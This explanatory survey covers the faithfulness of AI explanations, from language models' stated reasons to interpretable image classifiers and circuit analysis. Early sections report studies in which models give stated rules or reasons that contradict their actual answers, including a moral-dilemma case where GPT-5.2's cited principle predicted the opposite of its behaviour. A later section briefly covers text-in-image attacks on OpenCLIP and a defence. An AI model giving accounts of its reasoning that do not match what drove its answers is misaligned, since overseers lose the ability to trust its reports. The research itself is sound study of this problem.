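A stated reason is easier to test if it implies what the model should answer in another case. *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) asked models what share of an object's pixels must be red before the object counts as red. It then showed them line drawings with anything from none to all of the object coloured in, and asked what colour the object was. In one case GPT-5-mini gave a threshold of 50 per cent, described the apple as mostly white, and still answered "red". For objects with a strong colour association, its answers contradicted its stated threshold in nearly 60 per cent of cases. When asked separately for the share of coloured pixels, it gave estimates close to the truth, so misjudging that share does not explain the contradictions.

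All five models followed their rules less often for familiar objects than for abstract shapes, by 5 to 32 percentage points after correcting for how much of each drawing was ink. The usual colour of an object, such as an apple, evidently affected the models' answers, though their stated rules did not include it. Four of the five models named the usual colour for 15 to 25 per cent of drawings that had no colour.

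Nemitz and colleagues also tested 173 people, and their conclusion that humans do follow their rules is generous. People who stated their limit at the start gave 60 per cent on average but behaved as if it were 33, and people who stated it at the end gave 52 but behaved as if it were 26. The researchers attribute the gap to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured, but that error is usually 10 to 20 per cent and would explain only part of the gap. The firmer contrast is that people treated apples and abstract shapes alike, while the models did not.

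Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested models' forecasts of their own answers instead of rules. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, part of the evidence for a question, such as a film's poster without its plot summary. Each model gave its answer and predicted what it would answer with the missing part. The researchers then supplied that part. On the film-genre task, the answer changed in 70.1 per cent of cases for the median combination of model and missing input. The median predicted rate of change was below 10 per cent on every task. Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of 80 combinations, and in the other two no answers changed.

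The wording of the question partly explains this. The prompt included a remark that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing part would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that remark for two models, the median predicted rate for films rose from 10.3 to 32.0 per cent, still well below the actual rate. Models were also unreliable about answers they had already given. When given both poster and summary, they implied for 48.8 per cent of films that the text alone, and not the poster alone, would have produced the same answer. When the researchers ran the models on each part separately, this was true for 25.5 per cent.

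### Editing the evidence a model cites

Ding and colleagues combined written reasons with changed pictures. Their program prompts a model for an answer and a reason, picks out the visual features mentioned in the reason, edits one of them, and prompts the model again. In one case, a model identified a racket and gave its strings as the reason. After the program replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and the same reason.

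A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can rightly still answer "car" after the headlights are removed. It passes if its answer fits the edited picture and its new reason no longer relies on what was removed. On 300 pairs of pictures and questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 0.60, where 1 would mean passing every time, and five other models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026. The models adapted their answers to the edits more often than their reasons, so a model could switch to the right answer and still cite a feature that was gone.

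The score depends partly on the judge, which is also a language model. With GPT-5.2 as judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.54. Two people who checked 100 cases agreed with each other in 88, and the automatic verdict matched theirs in 83 of those 88. A failure can have several causes. The model may have inferred the strings from the shape of the racket, or it may have failed to see the edit. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports other cases, in which a model's attention fell on the right region but its text described the wrong attribute. Ding and colleagues say that passing is weaker evidence than failing, because it means only that this particular edit exposed no inconsistency.

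The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from questions without pictures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, treat a reason as faithful to the extent that it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age and one symptom. Five other language models tried to predict the answer to the second case, with and without the reason given for the first. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the reason delivers:

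(accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the result is 0.3. The 18 models tested scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own reasons helped more than reasons written by a different model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests a model's account of itself contains some information an outsider lacks.

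Between 5 and 15 per cent of the reasons misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue towards four men instead of steering it into four women, and its stated reason was a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, its answer was to swerve. Someone who had read the principle would have predicted the opposite, and could have predicted better by testing the model on a changed case.

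## Does it help to build the classifier so that its reasons are visible?

Post hoc explanations such as heat maps may not match the classifier's computation, so some researchers build classifiers with parts that people can read. Several such designs exist for images, and each makes a different part of the computation readable.

### The argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that hospitals and courts should stop relying on black boxes that come with explanations. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

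She starts by claiming that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model in every case, it would be a readable version of that model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which.

It is also not enough for the two models to give the same answers, because they may use different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

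This argument is convincing for an explanation that imitates a whole model. A narrower statement, such as "with the ears covered, the score falls to 0", can be incomplete without being wrong, and anyone with access to the model can check it. Rudin's separate objection to heat maps is that they leave out too much. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a husky, so they don't explain why either label fits.

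Rudin also thinks people assume that interpretable models are less accurate instead of measuring whether they are. She calls DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability fictional. In one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. On data about failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and interpreting the results helped her team find errors in the data.

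She offers a theoretical reason to expect more such cases. Many models often fit a finite dataset about equally well. If this group, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read. This is a conjecture about what usually happens, and the readable model may still be hard to find.

She derives a possible rule from this: nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

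### Why images are the hard case

Rudin's best evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, so a reader can understand a short rule about them. Even a short rule about pixels, such as "if pixel 40,312 is brighter than 120", doesn't help a reader understand the decision. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and that models with few variables make no sense when the variables are pixels.

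The stakes also vary. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) counts image classification on the internet as a low-stakes use, and few people would care much why a website labelled their cat correctly. The stakes are higher for medical images. Rudin cites a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicates the type of machine rather than the patient's condition.

An interpretable image classifier must turn pixels into features people can understand before it can reason in a way they can follow. A deep network usually does this first step.

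### BagNets: adding up small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, changed an ordinary convolutional network, ResNet-50, so that it can never combine information from distant parts of the picture before scoring it. A BagNet works as follows:

1. It computes 2,048 features for each small patch of the photograph. Patches are 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.
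2. A single layer of weighted sums turns each patch's features into a score for every label.
3. The class score is the average of the patch scores.

Drawing the patch scores for "cat" over the photograph makes a heat map. The class score is the average of these patch scores, so nobody has to estimate the map afterwards.

BagNet's design also rules out the kind of interaction between whiskers and ears that gave the two toy cat detectors identical Shapley values, as long as the two features are too far apart to share a patch. Each feature then adds the same amount to the class score whether or not the other is present.

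That simplicity limits what a BagNet can recognise. As Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. They found from the patch scores that the evidence for "tench", a large fish, often came from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They also found that a BagNet mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of the green edges of some sliced cucumber.

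### ProtoPNet: comparing with training pictures

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, wanted a network to justify its answer as a birdwatcher might, by pointing out that this head looks like the head of a known species. Their ProtoPNet takes three steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a list of 128 to 512 numbers at each position.
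2. The model stores ten prototypes for each class, each a list of the same length. For each prototype, it finds the position with the smallest squared distance d² and converts that distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant.
3. The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities.

A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest list of numbers from a training picture of the same class, so they can show the user the piece of that picture the prototype came from. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.499 to a stored head, and the wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a stored wing. The network uses these similarities directly to compute the class score.

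The weak point is that the model measures how alike two pictures look by the distance between lists of numbers that a deep network produced. Brendel and Bethge warned about an early version that two pictures can be close by this measure without sharing any feature a person would recognise. In 2021 Hoffmann and colleagues described this failure in ProtoPNet, which gave high similarity scores to patches that did not look alike to people. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, adds that noise and JPEG compression artefacts, which people often barely notice, can corrupt the similarity scores.

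Even when a match is sensible, a reader can't tell from a similarity of 6.499 whether colour, shape or texture made the two heads alike. The box around the head is also approximate. Chen and colleagues draw it by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of similarities, but the numbers at one position can depend on pixels well outside the box.

### Concept bottlenecks: naming the evidence first

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from the picture and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary networks into such models by resizing one layer to have a unit for each concept and training each unit to predict its concept. The training pictures must therefore have concept labels. The paper's bird model predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then used a single layer of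 weighted sums to choose among 200 species.

An invented model with three concepts and two labels shows the arithmetic. For a photograph of a cat, the first stage gives whiskers 0.9, pointed ears 0.8 and long snout 0.7. The snout score is a mistake, perhaps due to a shadow. The second stage multiplies each score by a weight and adds a constant:

| Label | Whiskers | Pointed ears | Long snout | Constant | Class score |
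| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.7 × (−3) = −2.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Fox | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | −0.5 | 2.6 |

The answer is "fox", and the table shows that the snout is responsible. Someone who can see that the animal has no long snout can set the snout score to 0. "Cat" then gets 1.8 + 0.8 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.1 and "fox" gets 0.9 + 0.8 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.2. The probability of "cat" rises from 0.17 to 0.87. No other method covered so far lets a user change the answer by correcting a reason.

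Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee X-rays. Their model graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. Replacing its predictions for two of these concepts with a radiologist's values reduced the model's typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

Correcting the concepts does not always help. Koh and colleagues trained some models to predict concepts and labels together, with a setting that controls how much the concepts matter. When that setting was too low, supplying the true concepts made the grades slightly worse. The units still had names such as "bone spur", but the second stage had learned to use their values as something other than measures of those concepts.

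### What else a concept score can carry

Researchers call this problem leakage. Concept scores carry information about the label beyond what their names mean. In the invented model, suppose the first stage scores "long snout" at 0.1 when there is a sofa in the picture and 0.3 when there is not. Both scores amount to "no long snout", but the snout weights for "cat" and "fox" differ by 5, so the sofa adds one point to the cat's lead without appearing in the explanation.

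With enough concepts, their names may not matter. Suppose the network's last layer has n activations, a, and an ordinary classifier computes a class score as w · a. Suppose also that each concept score is a weighted sum of those activations, so that c = Ga. If n of these sums are linearly independent, there are weights v such that v · c = w · a. With those weights, the second stage reproduces the ordinary classifier exactly, whatever the concepts are called.

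In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) showed a related failure in an existing method that labels each concept only on pictures of the classes it belongs to. When they replaced the concepts with random words, the model still came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two "concepts" per answer. This can happen because a concept marked as present only in pictures of one species is almost the same as the species label.

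According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models that force every concept score to be yes or no leak less, but they start with much lower accuracy and improve slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts. The paper's own method instead penalises concept scores for carrying extra information, and its accuracy rose with each group of concepts the researchers corrected. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) proposes feeding the model wrong concepts as well as right ones, because a model that bypasses its bottleneck should respond less to both.

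### Taking the concepts from the network

Experts or language models usually choose the concepts in advance, and some choices are useless. For pictures of skin lesions, language models proposed "warm to the touch". De Santis and colleagues instead take the concepts from a network that has already learned the task:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates mixed activations into simpler features, produces candidate concepts.
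2. GPT-4.1 receives ten pictures that activate a candidate strongly and ten that do not, and writes a name for it.
3. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 pictures.
4. The researchers train a new concept layer on these marks, followed by a layer of weighted sums with few non-zero weights.

Step 3 is needed because a feature's name is only a guess about what the feature responds to. The new layer learns to predict what GPT-4.1 marked under that name, so it doesn't depend on the guess being right.

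The fourth step limits leakage by keeping explanations short. In March 2026, MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* described this as a limit of five concepts per prediction. The paper's limit is looser, requiring only that the five largest contributions make up, on average, at least 95 per cent of the total, ignoring signs. Some limit is essential because the version for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 2,648 concepts, more than the 2,048 activations in the last layer of the network it came from.

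In one case, the model mislabelled a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it gave a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero corrected the label. Random words did worse than real concepts when explanations were short, but still far better than chance, so some leakage remains.

The method also explains a new model rather than the original network. De Santis and colleagues describe the new model as an interpretable approximation of the original. It is less accurate, so the two must sometimes give different labels. Someone who wants to know why the original network labeled an image "cat" still faces the problem Rudin described, unless they are willing to use the new model instead.

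### B-cos networks: one weighted sum per picture

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, keep the usual layers but change what each unit calculates. A B-cos unit scales its weights w to a total length of 1, giving ŵ, and shrinks the weighted sum of its inputs x when the inputs and weights point in different directions:

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

The cosine is 1 when the weights and the input point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With B = 2 and an input of length 5, a perfect match gives 5, while a cosine of 0.6 gives 5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.8. A unit can reach its maximum output only if its weights match the pattern in the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the pictures.

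For any one picture, the cosine factors are fixed numbers, so each layer just multiplies its inputs by a table of weights. Multiplying the tables of all the layers together gives a single table W(x), and the class scores are exactly W(x) · x. So for each photograph, a B-cos network produces the same kind of table as the four-pixel classifier, with a contribution from every pixel, and the contributions to each class add up to its full score.

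*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) notes that many ordinary networks also reduce to one weighted sum per picture, plus a constant. This makes the exact total less remarkable, but people can't make sense of the ordinary networks' weights, whereas a B-cos network's weights resemble the object when drawn as colours. When the 2022 team arranged nine pictures in a grid, the contributions for each label fell almost entirely on the matching picture, more so than with Grad-CAM, LIME or Integrated Gradients.

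However, the table is valid only for the picture that produced it. The contributions add up to the output, but they don't predict how the output would change if the picture changed. For example, a unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and inputs (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the contributions are 1.8 and 0. If the second input drops to zero, the cosine becomes 1 and the output rises to 3, even though that input's contribution was zero.

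### The cost in accuracy

The table shows the percentage of images each design labels correctly, beside the figure for an ordinary network. For BagNets, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the top five guesses.

| Design | Pictures | Interpretable | Ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet | 87.6 | 90.1 (VGG-16) |
| ProtoPNet on VGG-19 | Cropped birds | 78.0 | 75.1 |
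| ProtoPNet on ResNet-152 | Cropped birds | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| Concept bottleneck, stages trained separately | Birds | 76.0 | 82.5 |
| Concept bottleneck, stages trained together | Birds | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| De Santis and colleagues' method | ImageNet | 72.2 | 76.2 |
| B-cos version of VGG-11 | ImageNet | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| B-cos version of Inception | ImageNet | 75.4 | 77.3 |

Rudin is right that a loss of accuracy is not inevitable, since two rows show a gain. But both involve VGG networks, the weaker ordinary networks in their comparisons. VGG-16 is also a low standard for judging BagNets, because deeper networks were already more accurate. The later B-cos networks passed 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, and Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, showed how to convert trained networks into B-cos networks with a fraction of the computation needed to train new ones.

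A trade-off is easier to see within each design, where relaxing the constraint tends to raise accuracy. BagNets improve from 80.5 to 87.6 per cent when patches grow from 17 to 33 pixels. Concept bottlenecks gain about four points when the label can influence how the model scores the concepts, but this also makes leakage more likely. De Santis and colleagues' ImageNet model gains about 1.5 points on average when they allow longer explanations. ProtoPNet reaches 84.8 per cent on birds by combining three networks, but the user then has to read 30 prototypes per species instead of ten.

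Classifiers built this way can also be slower. A BagNet processes about 155 pictures a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, and the first B-cos networks took up to 60 per cent more computing time than ordinary ones.

Rudin's proposed rule would forbid a black box only when an interpretable model performs equally well, so gaps of one to four points would keep most of the ordinary image networks in the table legal. Her weaker proposal would be more useful here, because a hospital could then decide whether two points of accuracy are worth more than being able to correct a concept.

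### The step that stays opaque

| Design | What people can follow | What stays opaque |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet | How patch scores combine into the class score | Why a patch gets its score |
| ProtoPNet | How similarities combine into the class score | Why the network gives two patches similar numbers |
| Concept bottleneck | How concept scores combine into the class score | How pixels produce a concept score, and what else it carries |
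| B-cos network | How much each pixel contributes for this picture | Why this picture produces these weights, and which concepts they stand for |

In a BagNet, a ProtoPNet or a concept bottleneck model, the readable part comes at the end and is about as simple as the four-pixel classifier. Before that, an ordinary deep network still has to recognise a whisker. Brendel and Bethge say that by interpretability they mean only how evidence from patches is combined, and De Santis and colleagues write that concept prediction "remains a black-box".

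*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reduces the opaque part by combining two of these ideas. It builds a network from B-cos layers and inserts a sparse autoencoder, so that the label depends only on the features the autoencoder extracts. The class score is the sum of these features' contributions, and each feature's activation is the sum of the pixels' contributions. For one photograph of a school bus, a feature for the colour yellow supplied 4.3 per cent of the class score. A person still has to decide that the feature means "yellow". The weights in both sums also still change with the picture, so the sums show how much yellow contributed but not how the layers arrived at that amount.

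## How far can the computation itself be retraced?

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can log every step of its computation from pixels to label, including each multiplication and sum. The table for the four-pixel classifier is such a log. A log for a full-sized network would be just as exact but too long for anyone to read. Retracing a decision usefully therefore means finding a much shorter account that still matches what the network computed.

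### Four billion steps

ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network in research, needs about 4.1 billion steps to label one picture of 224 × 224 pixels. In each step, it multiplies an activation by a weight and adds the product to a running total. The first layer takes 118 million steps, because it has 64 filters and each filter takes 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 steps at each of 112 × 112 positions. A person doing one step a second, day and night, would finish the first layer after 3.7 years and the whole picture after about 130 years.

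At four bytes per product, the log takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, so storage is not the obstacle. Kate Saenko, whose group developed the heat-map method RISE, said in 2018 that researchers could always write down the millions of computations behind an answer, "but that's not useful to a human user" (Boston University, *Making Artificial Intelligence Intelligible*). As a test for a better explanation, she suggested that people who understand the process should be able to predict what the network will do next.

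A useful account would have far fewer parts than the log, and it would let a person say what each part responds to and predict what changing a part would do. An account can meet one of these requirements and miss the others. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a working definition of a circuit as a small part of the network that achieves much of the whole network's performance on a task, so researchers can find a circuit without knowing what any of its components do.

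### A car detector made of windows and wheels

The best-known attempt to meet all three requirements began with InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014. According to *Thread* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020), it has around 10,000 distinct units, few enough for a group of people to study one by one. *Curve Detectors*, an article from the same project, describes the hope that researchers could completely reverse engineer a network if every unit had a meaning and the connections formed meaningful circuits.

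*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car-detecting unit in one of the later layers. It receives input from units that respond to windows or wheels, and it responds most when the windows are at the top of its field of view and the wheels at the bottom. Invented weights show how a weighted sum can do this. Suppose a window counts +1 at the top and −0.5 at the bottom, a wheel counts −0.5 at the top and +1 at the bottom, and the constant added to the total is −1. As usual, the unit replaces negative totals with zero.

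| Picture | Windows | Wheels | Total with constant | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | Top: +1 | Bottom: +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overturned car | Bottom: −0.5 | Top: −0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| Bicycle | None | Bottom: +1 | 0 | 0 |
| House | Top: +1 | None | 0 | 0 |

This account has few parts, all named, and it can be tested. If someone swaps the weights for top and bottom, the unit should respond to overturned cars and ignore upright ones. Olah and colleagues consider such predictions the main strength of circuits, because a wrong account will fail when someone edits the weights.

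A larger example traces how units across four layers detect dog heads. One chain of units responds to heads facing left, and a mirror-image chain responds to heads facing right. Each chain suppresses the other, and a later unit responds to heads facing either way. When the researchers removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right, as this account predicts.

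The most demanding test concerned curve detectors, ten units in an early layer that each respond to curved edges at a different angle. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for this description. For example, the units respond to artificially drawn curves but hardly to straight lines, and when a picture rotates, one unit stops responding as the unit for the next angle starts. Each unit receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors along the path of its own curve, and negative weights from those at the opposite angle.

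Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then rebuilt the detectors. One of them set the weights by hand from this description, without copying the trained values. Over a range of radii and angles, the artificial units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, though they worked less well with varied colours and textures. The rebuilt circuit has about 50,000 weights. One person could set that many because most units in the family are rotated copies of each other, so an explanation of one covers the rest.

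This is the closest anyone came to fully retracing a part of InceptionV1, but the curve circuit contains less than 1 per cent of the network's roughly 7 million weights and belongs to the early stages, far from any label. Olah and colleagues accept that statements about circuits cover much less than statements about a model's behaviour, but they expect that, with enough effort, researchers could break the behaviour down into circuits. Describing the car detector does not yet explain why one photograph received the label "car", since many other units also affect that score.

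### Pictures made to excite a unit

To describe a circuit, researchers first have to work out what its units detect. The InceptionV1 researchers relied heavily on feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise one unit's activation. The result is a picture full of curves for a curve detector, and an anatomically impossible mass of eyes, snouts and fur for a dog-head detector. Olah and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link, because everything in the picture is there to raise the activation.

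Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, showed that feature visualisations, which are pictures made to excite a particular unit, can mislead about what that unit responds to in photographs. They modified networks so that a unit's visualisation showed an arbitrary picture, while the unit responded to ordinary photographs as before. They also found that unmodified networks process visualisations very differently from photographs, so a visualisation may excite a unit by a different route from a photograph of a cat. They proved that feature visualisation is reliable only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

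These results cast more doubt on the names of some units than others. The case for curve detectors also rests on photographs, drawn curves, the weights and the hand-built copy, so it would hold without the visualisations. The name of a late-layer unit is much less certain if it is based only on a visualisation that looks like a whisker.

### One unit, several meanings

Even a perfect picture of what activates a unit may not reveal a single concept that the unit detects. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Visualisations of this unit show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than a quality that all three share. Such units are called polysemantic, and they make circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

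Networks seem to mix meanings because it saves space. In InceptionV1, the layer after the pure car detector has no equally pure one and instead spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. In an invented example, two units hold three features, each represented by a pair of activations: (1, 0) for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for a dog. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's pair, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero.

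| In the picture | Activations | Cat reading | Car reading | Dog reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cat, car and dog | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two units can represent three features as long as few of them are present at once. If all three are present, their signals cancel. Sharing units this way usually works because most photographs contain only a few of the things a network can recognise, but it means that neither unit corresponds to a single feature.

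Sparse autoencoders, which De Santis and colleagues used to find candidate concepts, try to undo the mixing. From the activations x of one layer, such a network first computes a much longer list of features, z = ReLU(Wx + b), and then rebuilds the activations from them as x̂ = Vz + c. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the features:

mean of (x − x̂)² + λ × mean of |z|

The penalty pushes most features to zero for any one picture. In the example, an autoencoder with three features could learn the directions for cat, car and dog and give each its own number. In InceptionV1, sparse autoencoders have separated some mixed units into simpler features and found curve detectors that were missing from the families researchers had found by hand.

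Separated features are not always the units that the classifier uses to decide. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. The autoencoder turned the 768 activations at each position into 8,192 features and reproduced 99.8 per cent of the activations' variation. Many features had a recognisable theme, such as landing gear or cabin windows, but none of the eight that Sharma examined in detail responded to only one part. For example, the landing-gear feature also responded to engines.

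Sharma then switched off each of the eight features across the whole picture, one at a time. The score for the right class fell by only 0.098 on average, and the label never changed. Blurring the part of the photograph around the feature's strongest response lowered the score by 4.5 and changed the label in 22 per cent of cases, while blurring a random area of the same size changed it in 4.5 per cent. The features responded most strongly in places that mattered to the classification, but each accounted for only a small part of the evidence there. The study is small, and switching off related features together might have changed more labels. On this evidence, "the landing-gear feature was active" would be a poor explanation of why the classifier recognised a Boeing 737.

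### The connections that recognise a class

Researchers can also skip the naming and look for the connections a network needs. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues did this for vision transformers in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), using a method called Vi-CD. Each layer of a vision transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between patches, and an MLP block, which processes each patch separately. Every head and MLP block adds its output to a running total that all later parts take as input. The researchers call one part's contribution to a later part's input an edge.

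Vi-CD looks for the edges that matter for one class:

1. Take 128 photographs of the class that the network labels correctly.
2. Make a second version of each photograph with the object cut out and the hole filled by a plausible continuation of the background. This is called inpainting.
3. Run the network on both versions and store what every part contributes.
4. Go through the edges one by one. Swap the contribution from the original photograph for the one from the inpainted version, which is called activation patching. If the class score hardly changes, leave the swap in place and remove the edge from the circuit.
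5. Test the circuit by running the network with original contributions on the remaining edges and inpainted ones everywhere else. The circuit is faithful if the network still gives the right label about as often as before.

An invented photograph of a cat on a sofa illustrates steps 3 and 4. Four edges contribute to the "cat" score, and an edge stays if swapping it would lower the score by at least 0.5 points.

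| What the edge carries | Original | Cat painted out | Loss from swapping | In the circuit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Ears | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Tail | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| Sofa | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | No |

The full score is 9.3, and the two-edge circuit still reaches 9.1. The circuit looks almost perfect, although the sofa supplied 4 of the points. The sofa is in both versions of the picture, so swapping its contribution changes nothing. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, because they want circuits for recognising objects, not for exploiting backgrounds. But someone who suspects the classifier answered "cat" because of the sofa would learn nothing from the circuit.

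On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, Vi-CD kept fewer than 10 per cent of the edges and almost all of the accuracy. The best of the faster methods, which estimate the importance of edges from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads has 2,041 edges of the types that Żukowska and colleagues list, so a circuit of this size has at most 204 edges, compared with the billions of multiplications in the full computation.

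The accuracy figure is easier to achieve than it sounds because it covers only photographs of the class in question. It does not show whether the circuit for "tabby cat" would also reject a fox. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes, and report that the merged circuits could tell the two apart without further training. The main text describes circuits for every ImageNet class, but the appendix gives settings for only 20, including "tabby cat".

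There is also no single circuit for each class. When the researchers repeated the search with different photographs, two circuits for the same class overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of edges they shared divided by the number found in at least one of them. At that level, two circuits of 200 edges each would share between 150 and 178. Using more photographs made the results more consistent. Żukowska and colleagues think that the network contains several partly overlapping routes to the same answer, and suggest treating a circuit as one sample from a range of plausible ones. If they are right, an edge's absence from a circuit is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

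Their best evidence comes from changing the network. They studied OpenCLIP, a model that labels a picture by comparing it with written class names, and that can be misled by words in the picture. Adding the word "cat" around the border made "tabby cat" the top answer for 19.7 per cent of pictures. For 13 words that especially misled the model, the researchers found the edges involved and suppressed the activity associated with the text. With one large word in the picture, successful attacks dropped from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. With words around the border, attacks dropped just as steeply, but accuracy fell from 57.1 to 49.9 per cent. Suppressing random edges worked much less well, so the circuits capture something specific about how the text affects the label.

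Vi-CD gives a short, faithful list of the network parts that matter for a class, and some control over the network. It does not explain the decision about a single photograph or identify what each part computes. A single MLP block in ViT-B has about 4.7 million weights, and the circuit shows only that the block's output matters to some later part.

### Replacing the blocks with readable copies

A transcoder takes an MLP block's input and imitates its output using a small number of active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point in the network. If the imitation is good enough, researchers can replace the block with the transcoder and follow the features instead of the original weights.

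Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tried this on two versions of CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces. Their transcoders are cross-layer, which means that the features z found in layer i can contribute to the imitation of every later block j as well as their own:

ŷⱼ = Σ zᵢWᵢⱼ, summed over all layers i up to j

Here ŷⱼ is the imitated output and Wᵢⱼ holds the learned weights. In the main variants, only 128 features per layer are active for each patch. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the real outputs the copies reproduced. They then replaced the blocks with the copies and measured how accurately the model labelled pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. In the table, the two networks differ in patch width (32 or 16 pixels), and JumpReLU and Top-k are two ways of keeping most features at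 zero.

| Network and variant | Variation reproduced | Original accuracy | Last 5 of 12 blocks replaced | All 12 replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-pixel patches, JumpReLU | 89.8% | 80.42 | 80.18 | 71.60 |
| 32-pixel patches, Top-k | 90.0% | 80.42 | 80.44 | 68.90 |
| 16-pixel patches, JumpReLU | 95.1% | 84.34 | 84.28 | 83.12 |
| 16-pixel patches, Top-k | 94.5% | 84.34 | 84.32 | 80.94 |

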